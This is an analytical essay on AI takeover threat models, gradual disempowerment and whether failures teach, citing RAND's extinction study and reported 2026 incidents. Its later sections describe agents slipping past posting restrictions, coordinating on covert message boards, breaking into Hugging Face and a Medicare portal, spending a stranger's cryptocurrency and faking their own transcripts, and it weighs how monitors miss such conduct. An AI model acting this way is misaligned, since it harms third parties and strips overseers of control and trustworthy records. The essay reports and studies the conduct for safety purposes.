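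A reader of the notes questioned whether an AI that cared slightly about humans would give them even a slight share of its resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit money on apples. An AI might likewise prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, yet always find something it would rather do with the Earth. Greenblatt replied that he meant a different sort of caring, in which the AI gives up a small part of what it has. He noted that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't wipe out an alien species to gain one more galaxy.

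That reply explains which kind of caring would save people but gives little reason to expect an AI to have it. Greenblatt's evidence is that humans have it, at least to some extent. But humans are only one case, and they evolved among others whose goodwill they needed.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares also object that an AI could care about people somewhat and still give them a terrible future. This objection bears more directly on what survivors could learn. Humans who want to conserve nature might still remove mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to conserve humans might likewise want to change them. It might govern people by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or let them develop while steering them towards whatever it found appealing. It might grant every wish within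 a small budget, including the first wish for humanity to be destroyed. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and expect that AIs wouldn't care even this much.

Some of the dispute is about what to call these futures. A humanity edited beyond recognition would have descendants and perhaps cities, but its members might count as dead under Greenblatt's broad definition. He counts people as survivors if they still have roughly the minds they had before, and neither side expects those people to be in charge.

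### Few deaths or nearly all

A takeover that had a 45% chance of killing everyone and otherwise killed one person in ten would have the same 50% average death toll as Greenblatt's estimate. But it would be nearly twice as likely to leave no survivors as his estimate allows.

There are reasons to expect this two-peaked pattern, with deaths either fairly low or close to total. If an AI's factories were making the planet uninhabitable, people would fight back if they still could, and either they would defeat the AI or it would have to remove the threat they posed. Societies also protect their members up to a point and then fail abruptly. Hospitals, power grids and armies keep deaths down while they work, but once they collapse together, little stops deaths from rising towards the maximum. An AI that killed about a third of humanity and left the rest in peace would have to be strong enough to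 ignore the survivors' anger but not careful enough to have avoided causing it.

A reader of the notes made the related point that an AI only a little more capable than humanity as a whole would have to guard against missiles, sabotage or a rival AI, and that its plans would be much simpler with people out of the way. Greenblatt was unsure, and asked whether killing 90% of people would improve an AI's odds compared with killing 30%.

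A middling death toll looks unstable in any takeover that people notice and resist, though nobody has data on this. It is more believable if the deaths come from failed attempts by several AIs, or from a war in which some humans fight on the winning side.

### How hard it is to kill everyone

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They then tried to disprove it by finding such a scenario. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would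 try, and they counted only scenarios that left no survivors.

The RAND team found that even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads in the world, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave some people alive. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland, and burning the most fuel-dense places on Earth would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as finding "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction by this route. Replying to a reader worried about an AI starting a nuclear war, Greenblatt guessed that such a war would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity.

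The team found pathogens harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. They judged that a combination of pathogens probably could approach 100% lethality. But isolated communities would shut themselves off, so an AI would have to find and kill them. The team could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk and did not rule it out.

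Ordinary climate change would not be enough either, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer says a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic produced each year, would leave nowhere on Earth for humans to live. The report calls this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though its authors were unsure how AI would be instrumental in it.

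To carry out any of these plans, an AI would need to aim to cause extinction, control the relevant physical systems, persuade or deceive people while hiding what it was doing, and keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer adds that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. The Sociable, citing the report, notes that they could happen together. An AI that used two methods at once would need less from each, and a small surviving population might not live through the next natural disaster.

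The study is fairly good evidence that people would survive an attack made while they still ran the world, which supports Greenblatt's low figure of 5% for extinction in the takeover itself. It is much weaker evidence that they would survive industrial expansion after the AI had won, when extinction would be a side effect. The study rules out accidental extinction by greenhouse gases partly because an AI would have to hide the work from human observers, but after a takeover it could work in the open. And if a quantity of these gases smaller than a year's plastic production could make the Earth uninhabitable, an industry much larger than today's might release that much without anyone intending to make it so.

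In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue that anyone predicting extinction must explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail. Showing that AI could cause extreme harm isn't enough, because people live in many places and circumstances.

### What survivors could do

By Greenblatt's original figures, there is about a 75% chance that somebody survives a takeover, so the first condition for retrospection would probably hold. But a takeover by definition leaves humans without the power to act, so survivors who remembered the disaster would be unable to correct what caused it.

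Wealth would not change this. Greenblatt thinks that, after a few decades, giving humans an entire star would be a negligible loss to a patient AI compared with the delay of keeping them alive in the first place. With a star's energy to support their research, the survivors might establish which training method went wrong, at which company and in which month. But they would have to build another AI to use the finding, and they could do that only if the AIs ruling them allowed it. Those AIs would have more reason to forbid this than any other project, since a new AI could become a rival.

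Survivors could still learn useful things, such as which requests the AIs tended to grant. People under occupation learn a lot about their rulers in this way. Such knowledge would make survivors' lives better without giving them any say over what the AIs did next.

The cases just outside Greenblatt's definition are more promising. If AIs bought their power from people and kept most of their promises, those people might still have something valuable, such as land, a veto or a right to inspect. If an AI killed most of humanity and then stopped working because nobody was left to run the power stations, the survivors would have no ruler. The RAND team thought that today's infrastructure would almost certainly shut down after enough deaths. Those survivors would be free to act, and their descendants might one day build AI again. But the survivors would struggle to study what had happened, because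 the evidence would be in data centres without electricity and the few hundred thousand people left would be trying to grow food.

### Whether they would know what happened

Survivors of an open war with AI systems would know who had won, but probably not why the AIs had wanted to fight. The causes would lie in how the systems were trained and what went on inside them, and the winners would control the records of both. AI companies have trouble explaining their systems' behaviour even today, when they have full access to them.

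The AIs could tell survivors what happened, since they would have little to lose once nobody could use the truth against them. But survivors could not independently check the account, and an AI that wanted to keep people calm might give them a more reassuring one. The first generation would at least have its own memories, because anyone whose mind the AIs had rewritten would not count as a survivor in Greenblatt's sense. Those memories would cover only what people saw, however, and their children would depend on whatever the AIs let them read.

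*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a takeover whose survivors don't try to learn from it. In this scenario, one of several in the paper, a group of AI systems built to run companies becomes an oligarchy, and humans who accept its rule fight a global war against those who reject it. The war also draws in employees of the firm that made the AIs' entertainment robots, because they understand the technology. The side loyal to the AIs wins with their help. The remaining humans lead pleasant lives, and many fall in love with AI systems whose job is to placate them.

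Meanwhile the oligarchy builds a fleet of robots and an economy that no longer needs people. The survivors don't notice, because they are "no longer empowered to investigate matters of national or international security". When the new economy is ready, the AIs begin harvesting the biosphere, including humans, for materials and fuel.

The scenario is fictional, and its AIs could just as easily have kept the humans alive. But the people in it couldn't tell which would happen. If the harvest came within 300 years, Greenblatt would count the outcome as extinction, even after pleasant decades in which everyone seemed to have survived.

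## The view that control is lost gradually, with no single cause

The oligarchy in that scenario had to win a war first. Some researchers think people could end up just as powerless without a war or a takeover, through many changes that each seemed sensible, or at least bearable, at the time. Most people and most of the evidence would survive. The idea reached mainstream news in October 2026 with CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*. It has at least three versions, which are easy to confuse because they all involve AI taking jobs and unsettling politics.

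### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and culture serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over this work, institutions have less reason to look after people. David Duvenaud, a co-author and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks Western states have treated people well for the past two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth.

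People could gradually lose control even if alignment succeeds and every AI does what its owner wants. Duvenaud gives clickbait as a small example. The people who make it know it's bad, and many who watch it regret the time they spent, but anyone who makes something better loses viewers. Giving each of them a loyal AI wouldn't change that incentive.

According to Rob Wiblin's summary of the interview he recorded in August 2025, Duvenaud puts the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%. Doom here means the destruction of much of what humanity values, which is broader than extinction. Duvenaud gives this high estimate even though he calls parts of his own story fuzzy.

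### Harms that make each other worse

A polycrisis is a set of crises that together do more damage than they would separately. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI has insatiable goals. These assumptions rule out the usual causes of an AI catastrophe. Bales claims that AI will still cause several distinct harms, that these will interact to do much more damage than they would separately, and that the total damage could amount to an existential catastrophe.

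The harms interact because some of them weaken a society's ability to deal with the others. If AI raises unemployment and inequality, people who cannot get into the elite may try to overthrow it, and the unrest leaves the state less able to govern. Dealing with one emergency also uses up resources a country needs for the next, as when Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people can pay to avoid many harms, so the people with the most power to act may have the least reason to. Disinformation also makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

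Bales describes three ways this could end: a few people or states could gain lasting control, AI systems could come to make most of the important decisions, or AIs could take over a society too weak to stop them. The second is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Bales claims only that the whole chain is plausible enough to study. He accepts that one harm can prevent others, since a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation, but he sets such cases aside to concentrate on how things could go badly. So he explains how moderate harms could add up to a catastrophe, but gives little idea of how often they would.

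### Barak's hot mess

Barak's guess in his Windows on Theory essay is the hot mess, a catch-all category that has an initial advantage over narrower ones because it covers more possible outcomes.

He gives one rough path to disaster. People lose jobs and blame AI, fairly or not. The public turns against AI, companies build fewer data centres, and computing power runs short. AI companies reserve it for their most lucrative clients, which widens inequality. Then a terrorist group uses AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The American government panics and stops the general release of new models, partly because it wants the computing power for itself.

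From then on, only the AI companies and the national security agencies use the best systems. Rumours spread about what these systems can do, and one or two of them act in the outside world without permission. China stops releasing its models openly and starts a secret programme. Each side fears the other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they raced to build the hydrogen bomb. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary lead, and strikes first.

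Barak compares this gradual loss of control to the outbreak of the First World War. None of the countries involved intended a four-year global conflict, but structural pressures and one immediate trigger produced it. Nobody wants the outcome of the path he describes either, and several steps along it are attempts to make things safer.

The three versions would call for different remedies. If governments somehow kept people economically necessary, the process that worries Kulveit and colleagues would be much weaker. But the disinformation and cyberattacks Bales describes could still make each other worse, and the two powers Barak describes could still go to war.

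### From lost jobs to lost influence

The version based on lost dependence has the most detailed mechanism, which starts with employment. Duvenaud says that once machines are better surgeons, putting a human in charge of an operation will look irresponsible, like letting a child do it on Take Your Kid to Work Day. Hospitals would have to replace their surgeons even if administrators wanted to keep them.

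Economists object that people can always find work at some wage, because there is always more to do. Duvenaud accepts the principle but thinks employing people could be more trouble than their work is worth, just as most firms wouldn't want to hire twelve-year-olds at a dollar an hour even if it were legal. Investors would also have less reason to pay for universities, so fewer people would learn how the automated systems worked.

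People might still own the AIs and live off the profits. Duvenaud replies that the English aristocracy owned the land, had political connections and could see industry coming, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. He believes they became only slightly poorer in absolute terms, an outcome many people would accept. He admits he cannot decisively rule out humans collecting some small rent forever.

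The next step is political. If most people live on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, campaigning for a bigger payment becomes their main way to get ahead. If the total is fixed, one group's gain is another's loss. Duvenaud thinks a government could not tolerate today's freedom to protest if 30–40% of people had all day to block roads. It would also no longer need to let people move about freely to get to work. Voters could elect politicians who promised to keep humans in charge, but he expects competition with more automated countries to stop those politicians from keeping their promise.

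This step is easier to doubt than the loss of jobs. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies seek their votes. Barak thinks a permanent underclass could not be sustained while democracy lasts, because American voters across party lines dislike AI and a government would have to respond to widespread economic pain.

But pensioners' votes count because a government would need human officials and soldiers to ignore an election, and many of them would refuse. Duvenaud points out that if someone now declares himself president on the radio, others can ring soldiers they know and find out whether it's true. They couldn't do that with a robot army. Barak also worries that AI could erode these checks, and describes AI systems that would never leak, blow the whistle or resign if a government used them against its opponents. So he and Duvenaud disagree less about jobs than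 about whether elections would still bind the government once the state could run without human staff.

In the last step, people become less able to notice the problem and object. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions that treat human judgement as a costly bottleneck. Each time an institution bypasses people, it becomes worse at using their judgement, which makes bypassing them again look more reasonable. Eventually, people can still vote but lack the expertise and standing to challenge a decision.

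Citizens could use their own AIs to make up for lost expertise. Duvenaud expects governments to restrict these AIs, at first for good reasons such as preventing bomb-making, and perhaps later to stop them from helping people organise an effective protest. Anyone who suspected a ministry of hiding something would then have to investigate it with a weaker AI than the ministry's.

### Causes without an event

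An inquiry into such a loss would have trouble deciding what to investigate. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk with no single responsible agent and no single defining event. Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is a slow loss of influence followed by something quick, such as a coup. Investigators would then look for the plotters, and might treat the years in which the army replaced its soldiers as background, even though those years made the coup possible.

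Blame would be hard to assign because many of the decisions were good ones. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people may have sound reasons to hand decisions to more capable or reliable systems, but that together these choices can weaken the institutions they could use to change course. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that humanity as a whole has no defined seat of authority, no explicit objectives and no designed control system. Investigators often ask whether a disaster would have happened without a particular decision. If ten thousand companies had each replaced their managers with AI, the disaster would still have happened if any one of them had kept its managers.

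It would also be hard to say how much control people had lost, because they never had much. Even today, most citizens of a democracy might want a company to shut down a data centre and be unable to make it happen, because the company has legal protections. Sienicki and Sienicki avoid part of this difficulty by counting disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. The second condition is about the future, so people living through the loss couldn't confirm it from past events and would have good reason to keep trying to restore their influence.

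The First World War shows how such an inquiry might go. Historians have had government archives and generations to study the war, and they still dispute how much blame belongs to Germany, Austria-Hungary, Russia or the alliances between them. But John F. Kennedy had read Barbara Tuchman's history of the war's first weeks before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and it made him wary of stumbling into another war. He could learn from the war without historians agreeing on its causes, because he had a plausible account of how leaders had lost control of events and he still had the power to act differently.

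If Barak's path ended in a war that left governments standing, their successors might learn in the same way. They would argue over whether to blame the job losses, the terrorists, the ban on new models or the secret programmes, but they could adopt rules to address several of these. After gradual disempowerment, people might agree on the causes but have no leader able to act on them, as Kennedy was.

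### Inquiries that depend on AI

Investigators would probably use AI to search the records, and the records would be largely about AI. The risk doesn't require the AI to lie. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one person who relies on an AI adviser. It measures the person's loss of power as

*D* = *V*(alone) − *E*[*V*(advised)]

where *V*(alone) is what the person could have achieved at the start with no adviser, and *E*[*V*(advised)] is the value they can expect after dealing with it. The person's original goals determine both values. If someone could have reached 10 alone and can now expect 7, the loss is 3. A helpful adviser can make the figure negative.

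Under the model's assumptions, as the adviser's influence grows, the person can get less of what they want without relying on the adviser's messages. Their goals stay the same, because the model leaves out advice that changes them. An inquiry would have to consider both lost ability and changed goals. Changed goals would be harder to detect, because people whose goals had shifted might see the same history as an improvement. The inquiry would also need an estimate of how people would have fared without AI, which nobody would have observed.

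Researchers can still find the causes of slow harms. Epidemiologists learned that cigarettes cause lung cancer by comparing smokers with non-smokers, though no single death showed it. Researchers might be able to compare countries in a similar way. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences expects AI to spread at different speeds under different institutions, and thinks the European Union's social protections may help it absorb the shock. If Europeans kept more influence over their governments than Americans did, researchers could study why, but they would have to do so before competition pushed both toward the same outcome.

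Somebody would also have to collect the data from the beginning. Wiblin's summary mentions a planned Gradual Disempowerment Index to track how much agency people are losing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that long-running studies might detect the loss before the worst effects, but warns that people may hand over authority before they notice the small steps leading to it. An index could give a gradual process a date it otherwise lacks, when a measure passed a set threshold and someone had to explain why. It would be difficult to choose that threshold and to get anyone to act on it.

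### Whether people could turn back

Slow change should give people time to notice and reverse it. Jedlička makes a stronger form of this objection, saying that accounts such as Kulveit and colleagues' include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, and that people are only onlookers in them. But English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly to get rules on AI use. Jedlička notes that AI now threatens highly skilled workers, who may be better at organising.

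These cases are good evidence that people would notice and resist, but weaker evidence that they would win. Jedlička grants that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, and the machines stayed. The screenwriters had leverage because the studios needed their scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. Resistance is therefore much more likely to succeed if it comes early.

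Resistance could also divide society. Jedlička imagines a bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on AI in conflict with a movement of those it has displaced, and he thinks the expectation of advanced AI could disrupt society before the technology arrives. This makes a smooth, gradual loss of control less likely and something like Barak's path more likely, since the disaster he describes begins partly with backlash and panicked restrictions.

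Defenders of the gradual view reply that people can see a danger and still fail to coordinate against it. Duvenaud also uses the First World War, but to argue that people can see a war coming and make it worse by trying to prevent it. Bales argues that any group that gives up AI by itself may lose out to groups that keep it, and that the people best placed to intervene may be benefiting from the situation.

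Governments do sometimes coordinate against a slow, global harm. In 1987 they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but substitutes were fairly cheap and no country expected to fall behind its rivals by adopting them. Barak contrasts the quick response to Covid with the slow one to climate change, and fears that AI risk may resemble climate in being "diffuse, politically contested, and gradual until it is not". In that case, extra years would help only if people also found a way to stop competitors from taking advantage of anyone who slowed down.

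### Barnett's case for asking in advance

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, describes a catastrophe that people might prevent by anticipating it but could not fix by learning from it afterwards. He calls it his "modal tale" of AI doom, meaning the version he thinks is most likely. AI improves gradually, and the share of output that AI and robots produce rises from 10% to nearly 100% within one to ten years. People retire because their labour is worth little, and they hand real power to AIs while keeping their titles. At first nearly all the AIs are content to work for humans, though their values differ slightly from ours. Those values drift over time under competitive and cultural pressure, until the AIs decide to stop obeying humans. Humans end up disempowered or extinct, perhaps within decades of the first AI with general human-level ability.

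This scenario doesn't require anyone to have built a deceptive AI. Barnett finds that hopeful, because people could ask honest AIs to predict the outcome and advise on how to avoid it. This is his main reason for giving the scenario no more than a 50% chance. But he notes that there may be no remedy, or that only a superintelligence could find one, by which time it would be too late. People might also ignore the advice, or accept it but fail to coordinate.

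One reader asked why AIs that still wanted to serve humans would let their values drift, when they could monitor each other and correct any change early. Barnett answered that humans don't prevent such drift among themselves, partly because each small shift looks harmless and partly because preventing it would violate people's rights. He was somewhat optimistic because he thought people would be more willing to take extreme measures with AIs. The reader thought a rich society of AIs would easily have the resources for monitoring if everyone did it, but that some might skimp on it in a fierce competition.

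Honest advice would therefore help most while people could still impose such monitoring on everyone. In Barnett's scenario, that means before people retire and keep only their titles. In the fastest version, AI goes from producing a tenth of the economy to nearly all of it in a single year.

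## The view that most failures are survivable and teach

Barnett's remedy depends on people, or their AIs, foreseeing the trouble. Many who study technology distrust foresight. They would rather let people try things on a scale where mistakes are tolerable, see what goes wrong, and fix it. On this view, AI will fail many times in ways that people survive, and people will learn from each failure.

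### The cost of forbidding mistakes

The classic defence of this view is *Searching for Safety* (1988), by the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. It attacks what he called "trial without error", the rule that nobody may try something new until they know how it will turn out. Nobody can know that without trying, so anyone who followed the rule strictly could never try anything new. The rule also leaves existing dangers in place. A regulator who refused every vaccine that might hurt someone would prevent all deaths from vaccines, but not the much larger number from disease.

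Wildavsky thought a society becomes safer by correcting its errors over time. Fewer trials mean fewer mistakes to learn from, so more errors stay uncorrected. He and the anthropologist Mary Douglas had already warned in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that suppressing a risk in one place often moves it somewhere else, perhaps to people with less practice at coping with it.

Wildavsky's argument suits dangers that recur. A shipping industry that loses some ships learns to build better ones, and every later voyage benefits. The balance of harm and benefit changes if one mistake could end all the voyages, and Bostrom makes this exception for existential catastrophes. Anyone who applies Wildavsky's argument to AI therefore has to add the factual claim that the informative mistakes will come first and be small enough to survive.

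### Resilience instead of prevention

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue for something close to that claim in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to follow the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. The asteroid YR4 was a risk of this kind. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it would. A 10% forecast of nuclear war is different, because closer observation today is unlikely to reveal whether the war will happen.

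They don't think a government should restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. But the asteroid is an awkward example for them, because a speculative risk can also turn out to be a certainty, and the astronomers had seven years to find out.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect misaligned AI to fail early because organisations hand over responsibility in steps. Suppose someone tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it make important decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard this as an engineering problem, because developers can examine a model's inner workings and progress in AI also improves the tools for detecting lies.

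This is a good account of the powers people grant to an AI, but it doesn't cover powers an AI takes without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, before anyone had decided to trust them with anything.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, meaning a society's capacity to take a shock and keep working. They borrow the idea from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, who list four ways to govern a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution come before any harm, while liability and resilience deal mainly with harm that has happened. Resilience still takes preparation, and the measures Narayanan and Kapoor recommend include early warning systems, mandatory reports of harmful events, and protection for whistleblowers. These would help whether or not AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

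They oppose nonproliferation, the policy of limiting powerful AI to a few organizations, because it makes everyone's safety depend on one barrier. If a laboratory's model leaks or its alignment method fails, a society that relied on that barrier has no other protection. They admit that the alternative, releasing models openly, could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they want governments to be ready to change course.

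*Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, a May 2026 paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, returns to the subject. Its best example is the internet. Fifteen-year-olds could once bring down leading shopping websites. Engineers responded with better browsers, automatic testing, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, and nobody had to restrict access to computers. The paper doesn't claim that this was painless, and it calls governments' record on resilience underwhelming. It attributes that record to an American policy process so clogged that presidential orders look like the only way to get anything done. The poor record weakens the practical case for resilience, which protects people only after someone has paid for it.

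### Learning by releasing

AI companies use a form of trial and error called iterative deployment, in which they release successive AI systems and correct each one based on what the last one did. The fullest statement of the idea is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). OpenAI once expected general human-level AI to arrive in a sudden jump, and thought the only way to prepare was to treat weak systems with exaggerated caution. For that reason, it initially held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019. It now sees human-level AI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and it concludes that the best way to make the next system safe is to study the current one.

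OpenAI also argued that gradual release gives society time to adapt, and that some dangers appear only in real use. Sheahan (2026), writing for OpenAI's alignment team in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, likewise says there is a limit to what researchers can learn in a laboratory. Hundreds of millions of users will ask for things that no test designer would think to include.

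OpenAI added caveats that its critics tend to overlook, calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones and saying that it might confine some future systems to trusted users or secure settings. But Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, complained that the statement nudged the company towards releasing a model unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, called it a strong document given its assumptions, but strongly disagreed with several of them.

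In his Windows on Theory essay, Barak defends iterative deployment against people who would keep the best models inside laboratories and security agencies. He thinks closed settings allow more "silent (and hence riskier) failures" because nobody outside is watching. These settings are also where AI does its most sensitive work, such as helping to train its successor. He argues that a company that trusts a model with such work should also be able to build good enough protections to offer the model to the public.

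He expects the dangerous kind of misalignment to give some warning. Today's models mostly show what he calls bounded misalignment, in which a failure is still related to the task. A model asked to do X may do it in a narrow or forbidden way, but it doesn't generally pretend to do X while pursuing a secret aim. If that is right, people can use AI to monitor AI. If three monitors each miss a fifth of bad actions, and their mistakes are independent, all three would miss only 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Adding monitors would not help if they shared a secret aim.

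Barak thinks misalignment will either grow or shrink as each AI helps to build the next, because staying level would take an unlikely balance. He is optimistic that people can make it shrink, mainly by investing more and working carefully, and that good monitoring would show them if it didn't.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) gives a worked example of the method. A research model designed to work alone for very long periods had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. In limited use inside the company, it also did things that OpenAI's tests hadn't covered. It was told to post one result only to an internal chat channel. Earlier models had given up when restrictions blocked them, but this one spent an hour finding a way past them and posted the result on a public website.

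OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows a whole session rather than judging each action separately. When it replayed some of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and wrote that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". But outsiders had already copied the posted result, which went into a string of record-breaking entries in a programming contest, so even this small mistake could not be fully undone.

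In this example, the method worked about as well as it could. One day later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

### What a small failure has to do

Surviving a failure doesn't guarantee learning anything useful about a larger one. For a small failure to help prevent a large one:

1. Somebody has to see it.
2. Whoever sees it has to tell the people who could use the information.
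3. Someone with enough power has to act on it.
4. The small failure has to share causes with the large one.

A shipowner who loses a vessel to rotten ropes might see the cause, tell every other owner, and replace all the ropes in the fleet, but none of this would protect the ships from icebergs. Most arguments about warning failures concern the first three requirements, because people can observe whether those are met. Whether the fourth is met depends on what the large failure would be like.

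The incidents of 2026 are the best evidence so far on all four. Most of the detailed accounts come from OpenAI, perhaps because its agents behaved worse than other companies' agents, because it looked harder for problems, or because it disclosed more.

### Seeing the failure

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) describes a failure that staff saw only in part for two months. On 12 May, an agent in training left a note for other agents without permission to communicate with them. Other agents found such notes and began using them as a message board. By late May, an internal team had noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access, but the leaders who later handled the security response didn't know about the board or why it mattered.

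On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The security team closed one of the routes the agents had been using and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. Tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board. Within days they were inside Hugging Face's systems. About 1,200 agents were involved, and some 700 of them joined the attack, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by LawAI, a think tank on AI and law. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alarm went off.

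OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. By then it had used the investigation to make them better at spotting this sort of behaviour, so the check was somewhat biased in their favour. Even so, the result suggests that much of the problem was OpenAI's choice of where to use its monitors.

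That supports Barak's worry about closed settings. The model that did most of the damage was for internal use only, and it ran without the protections that OpenAI gives its public products. OpenAI later found that the public version's instructions and software could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The company had learned a lot about making released models behave but had not applied it to unreleased ones. A company can learn little from iterative deployment about failures that happen before deployment, unless it watches its own tests as closely as its products.

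Other delays were longer. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving by 16 October. Most dated from May or June, and the company found or disclosed them months later. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused its request. In another, on 26 June, an agent used a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet to pay for something it needed to finish a task. In its written reasoning, the agent doubted whether it had permission, but decided that the money was "effectively abandoned". OpenAI found out in September.

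Doubts like those help investigators because they show what the agent thought it was doing. Investigators can't always rely on them, because a model's written reasoning may leave out part of what shaped its actions. Models also sometimes suspect they are being tested.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning did best in OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face case, but they will catch less if that reasoning is incomplete. Good test results are also harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested, because it might behave differently when it doesn't. Barak expects tests for hidden aims to get harder as models become stronger and more aware of their situation. Both problems matter for his expectation that people would see warning signs, because he made it conditional on careful monitoring. Some of the records may already be wrong. According to LawAI, some agents in the July attack faked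 the transcripts of their own activity.

### Telling the people who need to know

The breach of an Australian government website shows how long information can take to reach others after someone has it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

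OpenAI's security team had noted the incident internally by 12 August, after going back through billions of test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed the agency's address for public tip-offs. Staff first saw the message the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia, 83 days in all. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reported that the prime minister said it had taken "way too long".

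Better monitoring could shorten the first delay. The second was a matter of choice or priorities, and no technical advance would shorten it.

Sometimes OpenAI chose not to tell the public at all. From mid-May, its agents took over a German-language coding wiki and made more than 15,000 edits. The company knew about this for weeks before outside researchers published it. OpenAI explained that the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. But people need reports of similar cases to learn how common a failure is.

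OpenAI also said it was past time to define standards for sharing such incidents. In mid-September it published its first six reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It was also introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). This process addresses the failure in May, when one team saw warning signs that didn't reach the people who needed to know about them.

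The law requires little reporting of AI failures. LawAI explains that the European Union's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", but defines these by harms such as death, damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. European Commission guidelines, which are not binding, extend the term to serious cybersecurity breaches. The Act may also not cover models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU, but not an episode in May when its agents flooded a public software library with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal passwords.

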